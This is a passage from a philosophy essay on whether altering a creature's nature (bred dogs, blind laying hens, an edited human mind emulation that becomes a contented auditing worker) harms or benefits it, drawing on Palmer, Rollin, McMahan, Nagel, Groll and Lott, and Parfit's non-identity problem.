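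One response is that we harm an animal if we create it in a worse condition than is normal for its species. The bulldog has then been harmed, provided we compare her with dogs in general and not with other bulldogs. Palmer doubts that this solves the problem. Small dogs tend to live longer than large ones, so there is no single normal lifespan for a dog. Breeders could also change what is normal. She imagines a breeder whose dogs live happily for about two years, then develop an untreatable disease and die within a couple of weeks. The breeder sells them to parents who expect their children to lose interest in a pet. If these dogs became popular enough, a two-year life would be normal and breeding them would no longer count as harming them, but Palmer says that an increase in sales would hardly satisfy people who objected to the practice.

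The firm can reply that pugs and bulldogs suffer, whereas its worker doesn't. This is reasonable, because the dogs' airway disease shows that a breeder's standard cannot make suffering good for a dog, but not that a maker's standard is irrelevant when the creature is content.

The short-lived dog is a closer comparison, since it enjoys almost all of its life and is exactly what the customer ordered. Palmer expects many people to find breeding such dogs outrageous, but admits it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Even if we set aside harm to individuals and consider only the total happiness in the world, breeding these dogs seems to be an improvement, because the families who buy them would not have taken any other dog. People may also be outraged by the breeder's attitude, in which case their outrage is weak evidence about the dog's welfare.

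We can avoid that difficulty by asking what the dog loses when it dies. With another healthy year, it would have enjoyed more walks and company. The breeder's plan for a two-year life is no reason to think a third year would have been worthless to the dog.

The firm might similarly specify that each worker run for three months and then be deleted, so that no auditor becomes too familiar with a client. A worker deleted on schedule has fully met its specification but misses all the auditing it would have gone on to enjoy. So a worker can meet the firm's specification and still miss out on what is good for it, even if auditing is the only thing that is good for it.

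## Animals altered to suit confinement

Breeders shortened pugs' faces to meet a written standard, but some scientists and philosophers have discussed altering farm animals for a kinder reason, so that they suffer less in cages and barns. The best-known example is a blind hen. Such changes are the closest real parallel to the edited worker because they fit the animal to its conditions without changing the conditions.

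Laying hens fare badly in most commercial housing. They can barely move in cages, and in large flocks they may pull out one another's feathers or eat one another. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports that changes in breeding, feed and housing have eased but not ended these problems. Blind hens seemed to offer a solution, because two researchers who studied them in the 1980s saw no feather-pecking or cannibalism among them.

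### More eggs and better feathers

These hens came from a line of Rhode Island Reds with a recessive mutation called *rc*, which destroys the rods and cones in the eye. Birds with two copies are blind from hatching, while birds with one copy can see and served as the comparison group.

Ali (1983), in *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens*, kept blind and sighted hens in flocks of two sizes. Each bird had either 1,000 square centimetres of space, a little over one and a half sheets of A4 paper, or 2,000. Over two months the blind hens laid 12.7 per cent more eggs than the sighted ones and took 44.1 grams less feed a day from the trough, yet gained about as much weight. They had better feathers and were less active socially, and crowding affected their performance less. Ali and K. M. Cheng published the egg and feed results in 1985 and thought it worth exploring the mutation's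 potential in caged laying hens.

Hens that lay more eggs don't necessarily have better lives, though. In Canadian Poultry's *Insight into Light and Reproduction*, a researcher says that blue-green light acting on the retina normally holds back laying, and that hens of another blind strain start laying early because they escape this effect. If something similar happens in *rc* hens, the extra eggs would be evidence of a hormonal difference rather than greater comfort.

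Ali also looked for signs of stress in the hens' white blood cells, adrenal glands and levels of the hormone corticosterone. He called the evidence of lower stress in blind hens circumstantial, and Sandøe and colleagues say that the 1985 article found no physiological difference. The case for better welfare therefore rests mainly on the blind hens' feathers and combs, and on comparison with sighted hens that had pecked one another badly. The experiment ran from when the hens were 20 weeks old until they were 28 weeks old, so it could not show how blind chicks cope or how blind hens age. Ali also did not test what the birds preferred.

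### Later studies of blind birds

Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, studied a different strain, *beg*, which is also blind from hatching. They put 24 blind chicks and 24 sighted ones from the same parents in separate pens and followed them for six weeks. The two groups weighed about the same at hatching, but the blind chicks were 4.7 per cent lighter after two weeks and 7.4 per cent lighter after six. Five blind chicks in one pen died in the first week. The blind chicks pecked less at their surroundings, sat and preened more, and bumped into walls and one another. On average they stayed 43 centimetres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 28 for the sighted chicks. They also walked in circles and pecked at the air, which the researchers classed as abnormal.

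Collins and colleagues then separated individual chicks from their pen mates, using either wire mesh or a solid wall. Sighted chicks gave more distress calls behind the wall, where they could hear and smell the others but not see them. Blind chicks called about equally often in both conditions, and less than sighted chicks did behind the wall. The researchers thought it more likely that the blind chicks were less aware of company, and so less motivated to seek it, than that they were too frightened to respond normally.

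The firm could similarly describe its worker as a creature that does not mind being alone. But Sandøe and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, think it very implausible that blindness changes a chicken's social nature. They suppose that the blind bird still needs company and has trouble getting it. A bird may stay away from the flock because it wants less company or because it cannot find the company it wants, and we cannot tell which from the isolation test.

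Hocking, Haldane and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch*, compared *beg* birds, which hatch blind, with a strain called *rdd*, which hatches with sight and loses it while growing up. This is roughly the difference between the early edit and the late edit. Adults of both strains behaved abnormally, and blind birds were generally alike whether or not they had once seen, though the *rdd* birds may have been more active as adults. Sandøe and colleagues report that sighted adults spent 21.2 per cent of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6 per cent for hens that had lost their sight and 8.2 per cent for hens that had never had it. These findings do not support the feeling that the late edit is the worst, but that feeling is largely about someone who would have minded the change beforehand, which a hen cannot do.

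In the same follow-up work, nearly 30 per cent of *beg* birds died, compared with 4 per cent of sighted ones. Sandøe and colleagues conclude that blind hens probably live worse than similar sighted hens, partly because of extended hunger in their first weeks. Collins and colleagues suggest that Ali and Cheng may have found only that some housing is so stressful that being blind in it is less bad than being sighted. This seems a fair reading, although chicks of some strains may cope better than others.

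*The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear*, a preprint posted in August 2026, gives some evidence that blind chickens are less fearful. The experiment again used the *rc* strain, comparing four groups of 45 blind birds with four groups of 45 sighted ones, and found no effect of blindness on weight. The experimenter turned each bird on its back, held it for 15 seconds and timed how long it lay still after release, since frightened chickens tend to stay down longer. Blind birds were harder to put into this state and usually left it sooner. By day 70, however, only blind males got up sooner than sighted birds, while blind females took about as long. The mutation also disrupts a signalling molecule in the brain, so it may suppress the response without making the bird less afraid. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the university approved the experiment in 2002,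 so the work may be much older than the posting date.

The preprint reports that blind *rc* chicks quickly learned where their feed and water were by walking in circles, which it describes as exploration. Collins and colleagues had counted circling among their chicks' abnormal behaviours, though they thought it might be an attempt to find stimulation. The two strains may circle for different reasons. But Michael Thompson would expect some disagreement of this kind, because an observer who sees the bird as a hen that ought to see will look for a symptom, while one who sees it as a blind sort of hen will look for a way of getting around.

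Blind chickens still need some changes to their barn. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007) reports that the researcher had to replace the usual nipple drinkers with hard cups, which the birds could identify more easily. The birds also adapted better when they had sighted companions to follow.

### Rollin's movable telos

The American philosopher Bernard Rollin calls the needs and activities that make up an animal's nature its *telos*. He holds that animal welfare involves fulfilling this nature as well as controlling pain. That sounds close to Foot and Kraut, but Rollin does not think anyone has to preserve the nature itself. "Telos is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it," he wrote in 1995, as quoted by Sandøe and colleagues. He sees no moral problem in changing animals' natures if the change would make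 them happier and would not endanger other animals, people or the environment.

Rollin limits such changes with a principle of conservation of welfare, which requires that an altered animal be no worse off. Valerie Racine's *Commentary on "Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement"* repeats the requirement that the alteration not create animals "more likely to experience pain, suffering, or other deprivations of welfare". Rollin was thinking in particular of laboratory animals bred to develop painful diseases. He thought scientists should be free to remove some of these animals' capacity to suffer if they could.

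Suppose a hen's telos includes nesting, perching and bathing in dust, and a bare cage allows none of these. A breeder then produces hens that lack these drives. If the old telos still set the standard, the breeder would have achieved little, because the new hens don't nest, perch or bathe either. On Rollin's view, the breeder may have solved the problem, because a cage can't violate an interest in nesting that the hen doesn't have. He therefore assumes that the standard changes with the telos.

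Rollin judges welfare by happiness as well as by how well an animal's life fits its telos. If fit were the only measure, a breeder could make any cage ideal by removing every need the cage frustrated, and a hen that wanted only to eat and lay would be doing as well as one that spent the day foraging in a field. Rollin can deny that the two hens are equally well off by asking which is happier, because the standard for happiness does not change with the telos. He needs the telos to identify an animal's current interests, and happiness to judge whether replacing one telos with another was a good idea.

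Sandøe and colleagues conclude that Rollin is not a perfectionist. On their reading, he wants people to count an animal's pleasures as well as its pains, and fulfilling its nature matters mostly as a way to provide those pleasures. The worker would then meet his principle if it enjoys auditing at least as much as the accountant's emulation enjoyed its mixture of choir, friends and tedious afternoons. The firm could probably show that. A critic could argue that losing friendship counts among the "other deprivations of welfare" even for someone who does not miss it, but this would judge the worker by a human telos it may no longer have. Rollin declines to judge altered animals by their original telos.

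### The blind chicken problem

In 2008 Paul Thompson, a philosopher who works on agriculture, called the conflict over such proposals the blind chicken problem. *Animal Disenhancement and the Non-Identity Problem* (Palmer, 2011) sets out his argument. A hedonist should welcome animals that suffer less. Someone who believes in animal rights will object to factory farming but has no obvious further objection to the alteration, and has none on the animal's behalf if the resulting creature has no consciousness. Yet many people recoil from the idea. Paul Thompson examined the usual attempts to justify this reaction and found them weak.

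He tentatively suggested that the objection is to the people involved, since the project displays "the vices of pride, or arrogance, of coldness, and of calculating venality". Palmer replies that someone could alter animals humbly and out of compassion. Adam Henschke had argued that compassion isn't the real reason, because an industrial farming company would pay for the work to raise profits and reduce criticism. In *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement*, Schultz-Bergin answers that a company's aims limit what its scientists can do but don't determine why they do it. A scientist who can't close the farms might still alter hens to spare them pain. As with the breeder of short-lived dogs, the maker's motives are weak evidence of how well the animal lives.

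John Webster objects on behalf of the animals themselves. He describes a telos as an animal's biological and psychological essence, "the pigness of a pig", and says that a stall too small for normal behaviour insults that essence even if nobody can find evidence of distress. He thinks blind hens are a problem for the view that only welfare matters, because people who hold it would have to approve of breeding them if the birds lived better.

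Sandøe and colleagues answer that blind hens could be an improvement without being the right choice, for example if breeding them delayed the search for better housing. So someone who cares only about welfare can still oppose them. They also explain the intuition as a sensible everyday rule, since quick technical fixes for complex biological problems usually fail. The rule has less authority when we consider a case in which the fix works.

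Their main reply to Webster is that a breeder of blind hens has not prevented any bird from living according to its telos, because blind hens have a different telos from sighted ones. They contrast these hens with a neutered cat, which has lost something. Webster could insist on comparing the hen with its species or with its ancestor, the jungle fowl, but he would then have to explain how an alteration can matter morally if it does not matter to the animal or to anyone else.

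This reply is harder to reconcile with their account of the evidence. They had argued that blind hens probably still need company, and that blindness keeps them from getting it. If so, breeding hens blind changes their telos with respect to sight but frustrates their unchanged need for other hens. Webster would then be wrong to think that this harm lies outside welfare. Hens that no longer wanted company would be a clearer test of his view, but the evidence doesn't settle whether blind hens are like that.

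Ortiz (2004) grants, with Webster's opponents, that an animal might be better off after genetic engineering, but she still considers blocking functions typical of its species an affront to its dignity. Her position has an advantage over Webster's because it does not depend on finding hidden suffering. Its weakness is that she must explain why the species' functions matter when the individual would benefit from losing one of them.

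Schultz-Bergin (2017), in *The Dignity of Diminished Animals*, argues that the typical capacities of a species matter only as evidence of welfare. A dog that can't walk is usually in pain or unable to get what it wants, so these capacities are a useful rule of thumb. He draws on evolutionary biology to deny that they are anything more. When an engineer removes a capacity because this will make the animal's life better, the rule is no longer reliable, and applying it becomes a bias. He adds that the appeal to dignity does not even cover some of the most disturbing proposals, such as "microcephalic lumps", organisms that would grow like animals but have no higher brain function. He thinks past injustice towards animals may better explain why altering them is wrong.

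The rule of thumb did fairly well in the case that researchers have tested. Someone who knew only that hens normally see would have guessed that blind hens live worse, and the later studies suggest that they do. Schultz-Bergin can accept this, since a rule of thumb often gives the right answer. His argument concerns alterations that do raise welfare, and it should persuade anyone who uses species norms as evidence of welfare. It will not persuade Groll and Lott, who think that doing well consists in living as one's kind does. The case against them depends on the appeal to evolution succeeding in the debate that Lewens and Millum began.

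### From hens to an edited human mind

Breeding a hen to be blind removes a capacity but seems to leave many of the drives that depended on it. The firm removed the worker's wants and left its memory and language intact. In *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, Paul Thompson uses "blind chickens" broadly enough to include both, since his list of strategies covers dulling an animal's senses, removing its drives and changing its typical behaviour. But the measured harms of blindness, such as hunger and collisions, come from wanting things that are hard to get, and the worker can easily get the ledgers it wants.

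Adam Shriver's proposal to engineer livestock that do not mind pain is more like the removal of boredom. As *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* explains, researchers have disabled certain genes and enzymes in mice, which still feel pain but no longer seem to find it unpleasant. Schultz-Bergin warns that suffering may depend on more than pain, and that many animals could suffer in experiments before one succeeded. The second warning applies with more force to emulations. A firm that needed fifty attempts to remove an emulated auditor's boredom would have run fifty human minds, some of them perhaps in great distress.

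The isolation test also suggests a way to check the firm's claims. The running case assumes that the wish for company is gone, but a real firm would have to show this. A worker that never calls a colleague might have no wish to, or it might be like the hen that Sandøe and colleagues describe, which still has the need but has lost some of its ability to meet it. Unlike the hen, the worker can report what it feels, although a clumsy enough edit could damage that ability too.

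Rollin's permission to alter animals is harder to extend to the accountant's emulation. A hen has an interest in food and probably in company, but none in what sort of hen she will be next month. The emulation could learn of the firm's plan during its unedited year and dread it, or perhaps agree to it. Caring about what one will come to care about seems to be part of the human telos, and Rollin's rule is that people should not violate the interests that follow from a creature's telos while it has that telos. Editing the emulation against its wishes would violate that interest at the time of the edit, even if the worker never had an unmet interest afterwards. In the early edit, no emulation runs beforehand, so none has such an interest, though the accountant may have had strong views about what became of her scan. After either edit, the worker may approve of the change, which no hen could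 do, but the edit may have produced the approval.

Ortiz's argument from dignity requires us to know which species' typical functions the alteration has blocked. Nobody doubts that a blind hen is a hen, but the two parties disagree about the worker's species. An appeal to dignity might seem stronger for a human mind than for a hen, since a person can understand that someone has diminished her and feel humiliated by it, but an opponent of the firm who makes this appeal must first show that the worker is human. The firm can make the same reply to anyone who appeals to the worker's telos in Webster's sense.

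Schultz-Bergin's argument applies to the worker almost unchanged. People without friends are usually lonely, so we worry about someone who has none. The firm has deliberately broken that connection, so the worker's lack of friends is no longer good evidence that the worker feels bad. Groll and Lott disagree with the hedonist about whether the worker, lonely or not, lacks something worth having, and the case of the hens cannot settle that disagreement.

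Some opponents argue from humans to animals instead. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* uses parallels with human disenhancement, the deliberate reduction of human capacities, to argue against disenhancing animals. It also appeals to the relationship between farmers and their animals, and to an ecofeminist criticism of domination. The parallel with humans may strengthen the case for leaving hens unaltered, but it can't also help us with the worker, because it starts from a judgement about altered humans, which is what we hoped to learn from the hens.

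Sandøe and colleagues compare a blind hen with a sighted hen in the same barn because they assume that intensive egg production will continue regardless of what philosophers argue. That assumption fits farming better than it fits the firm, which sets its own workers' hours. The edit spares an emulation a great deal of misery if it would otherwise have to audit unedited for sixteen hours a day. But the firm could instead let an unedited emulation audit until noon and then sing with its friends, and compared with that life, the edit may spare it only a dull hour.

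## Whether an edit can be good or bad for the one who undergoes it

When we claim that the edit spares an emulation some misery, or only a dull hour, we compare two futures and assume that the same emulation would have lived through either one. This is a claim about whether the edit benefits the emulation, and it could be wrong even if we are right about how the emulation is doing now. A violinist who loses a finger may still be doing well by most measures, even though the accident was bad for her, and a patient may be doing badly after an operation that did him a great deal of good.

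We can judge how the worker is doing from the facts about its life and a standard to measure them by. To judge whether the edit harmed or benefited anyone, we also need someone who would have had a different life without it, and a way to compare the two lives.

### Seventy, thirty-five and ninety-five

Suppose, with invented figures, that the accountant's emulation meets 70 per cent of the human standard during its unedited year. It has friends and useful work, but it gets bored and misses the choir. After the edit, someone who still thinks the emulation is human judges that it meets 35 per cent of the human standard, while someone who thinks it is an auditing mind judges that it meets 95 per cent of the standard for auditing minds.

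If the worker is human, its life is half as good as it was, because both figures belong to the same scale. Subtracting 70 from 95 is meaningless because those figures belong to different scales, so the firm can't claim the 25-point gain it would prefer. Similarly, we can't tell which of two climbers is higher just from the percentage of the ascent each has completed. A climber 70 per cent of the way up a 4,000-metre mountain is at 2,800 metres, while one 95 per cent of the way up a 1,000-metre hill is at 950. If the hill were 3,000 metres high, the second climber would be at 2,850 metres, slightly above the first.

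If a complete human life is worth 100 units of welfare, a complete auditing life is worth *c* units, and welfare is proportional to the percentage, then the emulation had 70 units before the edit and the worker now has 0.95*c*. The edit was an improvement only if *c* is more than about 73.7. If *c* is 40, the worker has 38 units, a loss of 32, which is nearly as large as the loss when the worker is judged by the human standard. If *c* is 90, the worker has 85.5 units, a gain of 15.5.

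We cannot find *c* in either standard, because one describes a good human life and the other a good auditing life, and neither includes a ranking of the two lives. Setting a value for *c* requires a further measure that applies to both kinds, such as how much enjoyment each life contains. A follower of a strictly nature-relative account has no such measure, so she can say that the emulation was doing fairly well as a human being and that the worker is doing very well as an auditing mind, but not that the edit was an improvement.

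### The tiger that became a phiger

Groll and Lott would say that nobody ever needs to make this comparison. They imagine a phiger, a tiger altered so that it can do philosophy, and someone asking whether a particular animal would be better off as a tiger or as a phiger. They answer that if the change is radical enough, the phiger is a different individual from the tiger. If the same individual survives, its form must have remained stable enough for us to go on judging it as before. No individual therefore moves from one standard to another. They conclude that it makes no sense to pursue radical enhancement on the grounds that it will be good for us.

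On this view, the firm cannot say that it raised anyone from 70 to 95. If the worker is an auditing mind, the emulation did not become it, so the worker's good life is not an improvement in the emulation's life. For the same reason, the firm's critics cannot say that the emulation now has a worse life as an auditing mind.

Groll and Lott do allow that human form could gradually change a great deal, much as Theseus's ship could if sailors replaced one plank at a time, and they think small enhancements might contribute to this. It is less clear what they should say about gradual changes to one individual. Suppose the firm spreads the edit over a hundred nights, each night weakening boredom, curiosity and the wish for company by a hundredth of their original strength. No single night seems to change enough to replace one individual with another, so the emulation appears to survive and to fall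 from 70 per cent to 35. If the firm made all the changes in one night, Groll and Lott might say that a new individual had replaced the emulation, even though the resulting worker would be exactly the same.

They could reply that the emulation also disappears in the gradual case, though not on any particular night. But there is reason to doubt that it disappears in either case. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), McMahan objected to a view he found in the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. On this view, an individual can't survive leaving its species, and nobody can belong to the human species without certain mental capacities. It follows that some brain injuries would end the person's existence even if the patient remained conscious. McMahan finds this implausible, and most families would agree, since they go on visiting the patient as the person they have always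 known.

Groll and Lott can avoid McMahan's objection because they think a human being can lack a human capacity and still be human. The firm has more trouble, because to claim that the emulation no longer exists, it has to hold that a mind could not survive losing its boredom and its interest in other people, even if its memory, language and reasoning were unharmed.

### Nagel's contented infant

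Nagel's *Death* (1970) described the intelligent adult with a brain injury whom Kraut later compared with a contented baby. In Nagel's version, a custodian can satisfy all the man's remaining desires, so he has no cares. Nagel says that most people would consider this a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself. But apart from his size, he is in the same condition as when he was three months old, and nobody pitied him then. Nagel therefore asks "who is there to pity?", since the intelligent adult seems to have disappeared and the one who remains is happy with a full stomach and a dry nappy.

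He answers that the misfortune belongs to the intelligent adult. We miss it if we look only at the man's present condition, because good and bad fortune mostly belong to someone with a history and a range of possibilities. We have to consider the person he was and the person he could have been by now.

Nagel also argues more generally that something can be bad for people who don't mind it. He thinks it is bad for a man to be betrayed by his friends even if he never finds out. In Nagel's view, discovering a betrayal hurts because being betrayed is bad. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts, it would be unclear why the discovery should hurt. He also mentions a man who cheerfully wastes his life looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. This man resembles the worker more than the infant does, since he is intelligent, absorbed in what he does and happy. However,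 audits protect people from fraud, while the asparagus project achieves nothing, so we may think the man's life is wasted because it is futile rather than narrow.

The infant case does not refute Groll and Lott by itself. Since human infants have a human form, Groll and Lott can say that the injured man is still human and has lost most of what a human life needs. But suppose the injury were so severe that the creature left behind had some other form, by whatever test they prefer. They would then seem committed to saying that nobody was worse off. It would be very strange if a surgeon who had damaged a patient's brain could make the operation harmless by cutting out a little more. The firm could likewise answer any complaint of damage by removing a few more of the emulation's interests.

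Groll and Lott can avoid this result by accepting Nagel's view that death is bad because of the life it takes away, not because being dead is unpleasant. The loss belongs to the person who died, even if we can't say when he suffers it. If the edit ended the emulation, the emulation lost the years of friendship and singing it would otherwise have had. Groll and Lott can agree, because they deny only that the tiger becomes better or worse off *as a phiger*. The late edit can therefore be bad for the emulation whether the firm has damaged it, as it has if the worker is human, or has done something more like killing it, as it has if the worker is an auditing mind and the emulation is gone.

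Benefits are different, because if the tiger ceases to exist when the phiger begins, the tiger gains nothing from the phiger's philosophy. Likewise, if the edit ends the emulation, the emulation gains nothing from the auditing mind's happy life. Such an edit could be good for the emulation only in the way that death can be good for someone, by sparing it a future worse than none. That might be true if the firm would otherwise have made it audit unedited for sixteen hours a day with no prospect of release.

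Nagel asks whether an unrealised possibility is still a loss when no member of one's species could have realised it. He says that blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for a man if human beings were naturally blind. But he doubts that this settles whether death in old age is a misfortune. If everyone inevitably died after six months of agony, the agony would be just as unpleasant. He adds that living has taught us to appreciate the goods that death takes away, whereas a mole cannot appreciate sight. The late-edited worker is hard to classify this way because, although it can recall an evening with friends in detail and once knew what was good about it, it may now be as indifferent to company as a mole is to sight.

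### Being well off and being fortunate

McMahan's distinction between well-being and fortune helps explain why the figures of 95 and 70 are misleading. An individual's level of well-being is how much good its life contains. Whether it is *fortunate*, in his technical sense, depends on how that level compares with a standard suited to the individual. A contented dog has much lower well-being than most people, but we don't think it is unfortunate. We would pity a person whose life contained only that much good.

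The firm's 95 per cent is closer to a measure of fortune than of well-being. An edit that lowers the standard could make someone more fortunate without adding anything good to their life. McMahan gives an example of the opposite effect, in which doctors raise a man's mental capacities but his actual state stays the same. The man is then less fortunate because he falls further short of what he could have. Similarly, if the firm gave its worker a great gift for composing but kept it on ledgers, the worker would be less fortunate even if it enjoyed each day as much as before.

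To find out whether an edit benefited someone, we should first ask what happened to their well-being. Someone can miss out on a benefit without being unfortunate. McMahan would be better off if he could walk on walls, as flies do, but he does not consider himself unfortunate for being unable to.

McMahan argues that people usually judge how fortunate an individual is by the standard of its species. On this view, a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below what the capacities typical of its species make possible. He thinks this is better than using the species' average well-being, since human life has at times been generally miserable and nearly everyone was unfortunate. But he rejects this version too.

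McMahan's (2002) main counterexample to the view that species sets the standard, in *The Ethics of Killing*, is an enhanced chimpanzee he calls the Superchimp. Scientists give a newborn chimpanzee a gene therapy that makes its brain develop more like a human brain. As an adult, it has the mind of a ten-year-old child, but after some years brain damage returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. On that view, it has suffered a loss but is not now in an unfortunate state, like a multimillionaire who has lost one million dollars. McMahan thinks this conclusion is wrong. If a ten-year-old child suffered the same decline, we would think the child's condition pitiable, and the Superchimp has fallen just as far.

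McMahan then supposes that the enhancement is heritable, and that enhanced chimpanzees eventually outnumber ordinary ones. The ordinary chimpanzees are now far below what is typical of their species. By that standard they have become unfortunate, although their lives are as good as ever, which McMahan considers absurd. He does not think we can avoid this by calling the enhanced animals a new species, because they have chimpanzee parents and can breed with other chimpanzees. And if a large inherited improvement were enough to create a new species, a large inherited impairment should be enough too, so some people with cognitive disabilities would not be human.

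McMahan instead compares an individual's well-being with the well-being that its own highest capacities have made possible. He imagines that Bertrand Russell and a much less gifted man both have strokes that leave them with the minds of contented dogs. Both men are human and now have the same well-being, but he thinks Russell is more unfortunate because he has lost more. Past capacities can't be the whole standard, though, because if brain damage stops an infant's mind from developing, the child will never have had higher capacities than an infant's, yet we still think it unfortunate as it grows up. So McMahan also counts capacities that an individual had the potential to develop by its present age.

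This potential has to be intrinsic, meaning that its physical basis is already present in the individual. Otherwise, as soon as the gene therapy existed, every untreated chimpanzee would be unfortunate for not having received it.

By McMahan's standard, the late-edited worker is unfortunate if it is the same individual as the emulation, because for a year it could enjoy friendship and music. Calling it an auditing mind makes no difference, since the comparison is with its own past capacities, not those of its kind. If the early-edited worker began to exist when it first ran, it never had these capacities and would be unfortunate only if it had the intrinsic potential for them. If the firm had destroyed the circuits involved, the worker would have had no such potential. But if a technician could restore the wish for company by reversing one setting, most of the physical basis would still be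 there. McMahan admits that intrinsic potential is difficult to define, as this case illustrates.

These results give some support to the feeling that the late edit is the worst, as does McMahan's further judgement that losing a capacity is worse than losing only the potential for it. Even if both workers are unfortunate, the late-edited one has lost more.

But McMahan's view has an uncomfortable consequence. He imagines two infants whose minds will never develop further. One suffered brain damage, while the other never had the potential for a more developed mind. On his account, the injured infant is unfortunate but the other is not. He defends this by saying that if doctors could treat only one of them, many of us would think it more important to repair the injury. Similarly, if a technician had time to restore only one worker's wish for company, McMahan's reasoning would favour the one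 who was edited late. But someone who thinks that both infants have an equally strong claim to treatment will think the same of the two workers.

Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan has less reason than he believes to reject comparisons with an individual's species. McMahan agrees that how fortunate someone is depends partly on how others are doing. A person halfway between the best and the worst life possible for her might count as very fortunate if nearly everyone else were lower. Grau thinks that since McMahan allows such comparisons, he should also accept an individual's species as a legitimate comparison group. This seems reasonable for a human being or a chimpanzee, but it again raises the question of which group the worker belongs to.

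McMahan also has trouble comparing individuals who belong to different groups. He considers placing Albert Einstein in a different group from someone of below-average ability. Einstein might be further below the best life possible for him than the other person is below hers, yet still have more well-being. McMahan says that his account, as first stated, does not determine which of them is more fortunate, just as it does not rank a fortunate dog against a fortunate person. The figures of 95 and 70 raise the same problem. McMahan can still ask which individual has more well-being, but someone with a strictly nature-relative account cannot.

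### Agar and Bostrom on becoming posthuman

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that becoming posthuman, with capacities far beyond any present human's, could be good for a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) counts him among the enthusiasts for enhancement, who argue that the human condition has always been changing. People have, for instance, become less vulnerable to their surroundings and extended their moral concern to more of humanity. On this view, we have no reason to keep something just because it has always been part of human life.

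Nicholas Agar replies that some of our values are relative to our species, and that we are justified in protecting them. The encyclopedia lists him with writers who would reject enhancements that alienate people from their former selves, families and communities. A human could have good reason to refuse such a change even if the resulting posthuman would be delighted with it.

On Agar's view, the emulation could reasonably object to the firm's plan during its unedited year, because it cares about the accountant's sister and its own friends and would not after the edit. That is a good reason for a human mind to refuse, whatever an auditing mind would think of it. But if such values hold only for members of a species, and the edit takes the worker out of the species, the worker has no reason to regret the change. Agar's relativism therefore supports the emulation's refusal but does not show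 that the worker is doing badly.

Bostrom is right about a particular change only if the same individual lives both lives and the posthuman life is better by some measure. This is easiest to believe when a change adds capacities and leaves a person's attachments alone. Suppose the firm gave the emulation a perfect memory for music and three hundred more years of runtime, and it kept singing with its friends. Groll and Lott could welcome this too, because it would help the emulation live a human life.

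They disagree with Bostrom about changes that replace most of what a human being cares about. He would have to show that a human could survive such a change and that the new goods were better than the old ones. He need not claim that we are unfortunate now, since people can lack an ability, such as walking on walls, without being unfortunate.

The firm might use Bostrom's argument to say that complete and lasting absorption in one's work is a great good that no human has ever fully enjoyed. It would then have to claim that the emulation survived the edit, since otherwise the emulation did not benefit. But if the emulation survived, it also lost its friends and its interest in having any, and the firm would have to show that the absorption was worth more than what it lost.

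### The non-identity problem

Before the late edit, somebody already existed who had something to lose. That may not be true of the other two versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar difficulty with the claim that enhancing children before birth deprives them of their authentic identities, since such children have no earlier identity to lose.

Derek Parfit called the general difficulty the non-identity problem. In his best-known example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now instead of waiting until she can give a child a better start. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so waiting would not have made the child she has better off. If that child's life is worth living, it is hard to see how her decision harmed it. McMahan makes the same point about some congenital disabilities.

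Palmer's argument about the bulldog had the same form, and in 2011 she applied the problem to animals altered to suit farms. A breeder who produces blind chicks by choosing their parents has not taken away any bird's sight. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* explains that the problem arises when someone intervenes before the individual exists. A scientist who altered a grown pig so that it no longer minded pain would instead be changing an existing animal that had minded pain before.

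Whether the early edit raises the problem depends on when the worker's life began. Nagel says that one person's possible lives can branch from a common beginning, but that lives with different beginnings belong to different people, even if they end the same way. He uses this to explain why nobody could have been born much earlier than they were. If an emulation's life begins with the scan, an edited life and an unedited life can branch from the same beginning. The worker could have had the unedited one, and the edit deprived it of friendship and music. If an emulation's life begins when it first runs, the firm chose between creating this worker and creating somebody else.

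The comparison with eggs and sperm seems to favour the scan, the nearest thing an emulation has to a fertilised egg. However, the firm could run edited and unedited versions of the scan side by side. The edited worker then can't complain that it should have been the unedited emulation, because that is another individual. But an identical twin injured in the womb can say that she should have been healthy without saying that she should have been her sister. The edited worker could likewise say that it should have been able to enjoy company, so it may still have been a victim of the edit.

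The problem is most serious for the edited line. Each of the hundred thousand workers exists because the firm copied a mind it had already edited. Without the edit, the firm might have run a few unedited emulations, or none, but it would not have created these workers. If each copy is a new individual with a life worth living, the edit has not made any of them worse off. In that case, anyone who thinks the edited line is the worst version because it is the largest can't justify that view just by adding up a hundred thousand injuries.

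Nagel believes that we are all fortunate to have been born, although never existing would not have been a misfortune for us. Similarly, a worker in the line could be glad that the firm copied the file, even though no worker would have lost anything if the firm had left the file alone.

### An edited copy whose original still runs

Suppose that, after the emulation's first year, the firm copies it, edits the copy before running it, and leaves the original unedited, still bored but with its friends. The original has lost nothing. The copy remembers the same year as the late-edited worker, and the two now think and feel alike. But if the copy's life began when it first ran, it never had friends to lose, and the original is living the unedited future that the late-edited worker missed, which was never the copy's.

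The firm could then delete the original the next day. The result would look exactly like that of the late edit, with one contented auditor and no emulation that misses the choir. Someone who thinks the late edit ended the emulation can treat the two procedures alike, since each ends the emulation and creates an auditing mind. Someone who thinks the emulation survives the late edit in a damaged state has to distinguish them, because the late edit injures one emulation, while the other procedure creates an impaired copy and then kills a healthy original. On either view, the original loses nothing until the firm deletes it, so a firm that kept its originals running would avoid the loss that makes the late edit seem so bad.

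The edited copy may still be doing badly. If it is human, it meets only 35 per cent of the human standard, whether or not it could ever have had more. Parfit concluded that one choice can be worse than another even when it is worse for nobody. The firm could instead have created a second unedited emulation, with a life at 70 per cent. If the edited copy is human, the firm chose the worse life. If the copy is an auditing mind at 95 per cent, we can't tell which life is better without a value for *c*.

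## Accounts that judge a mind without reference to its species

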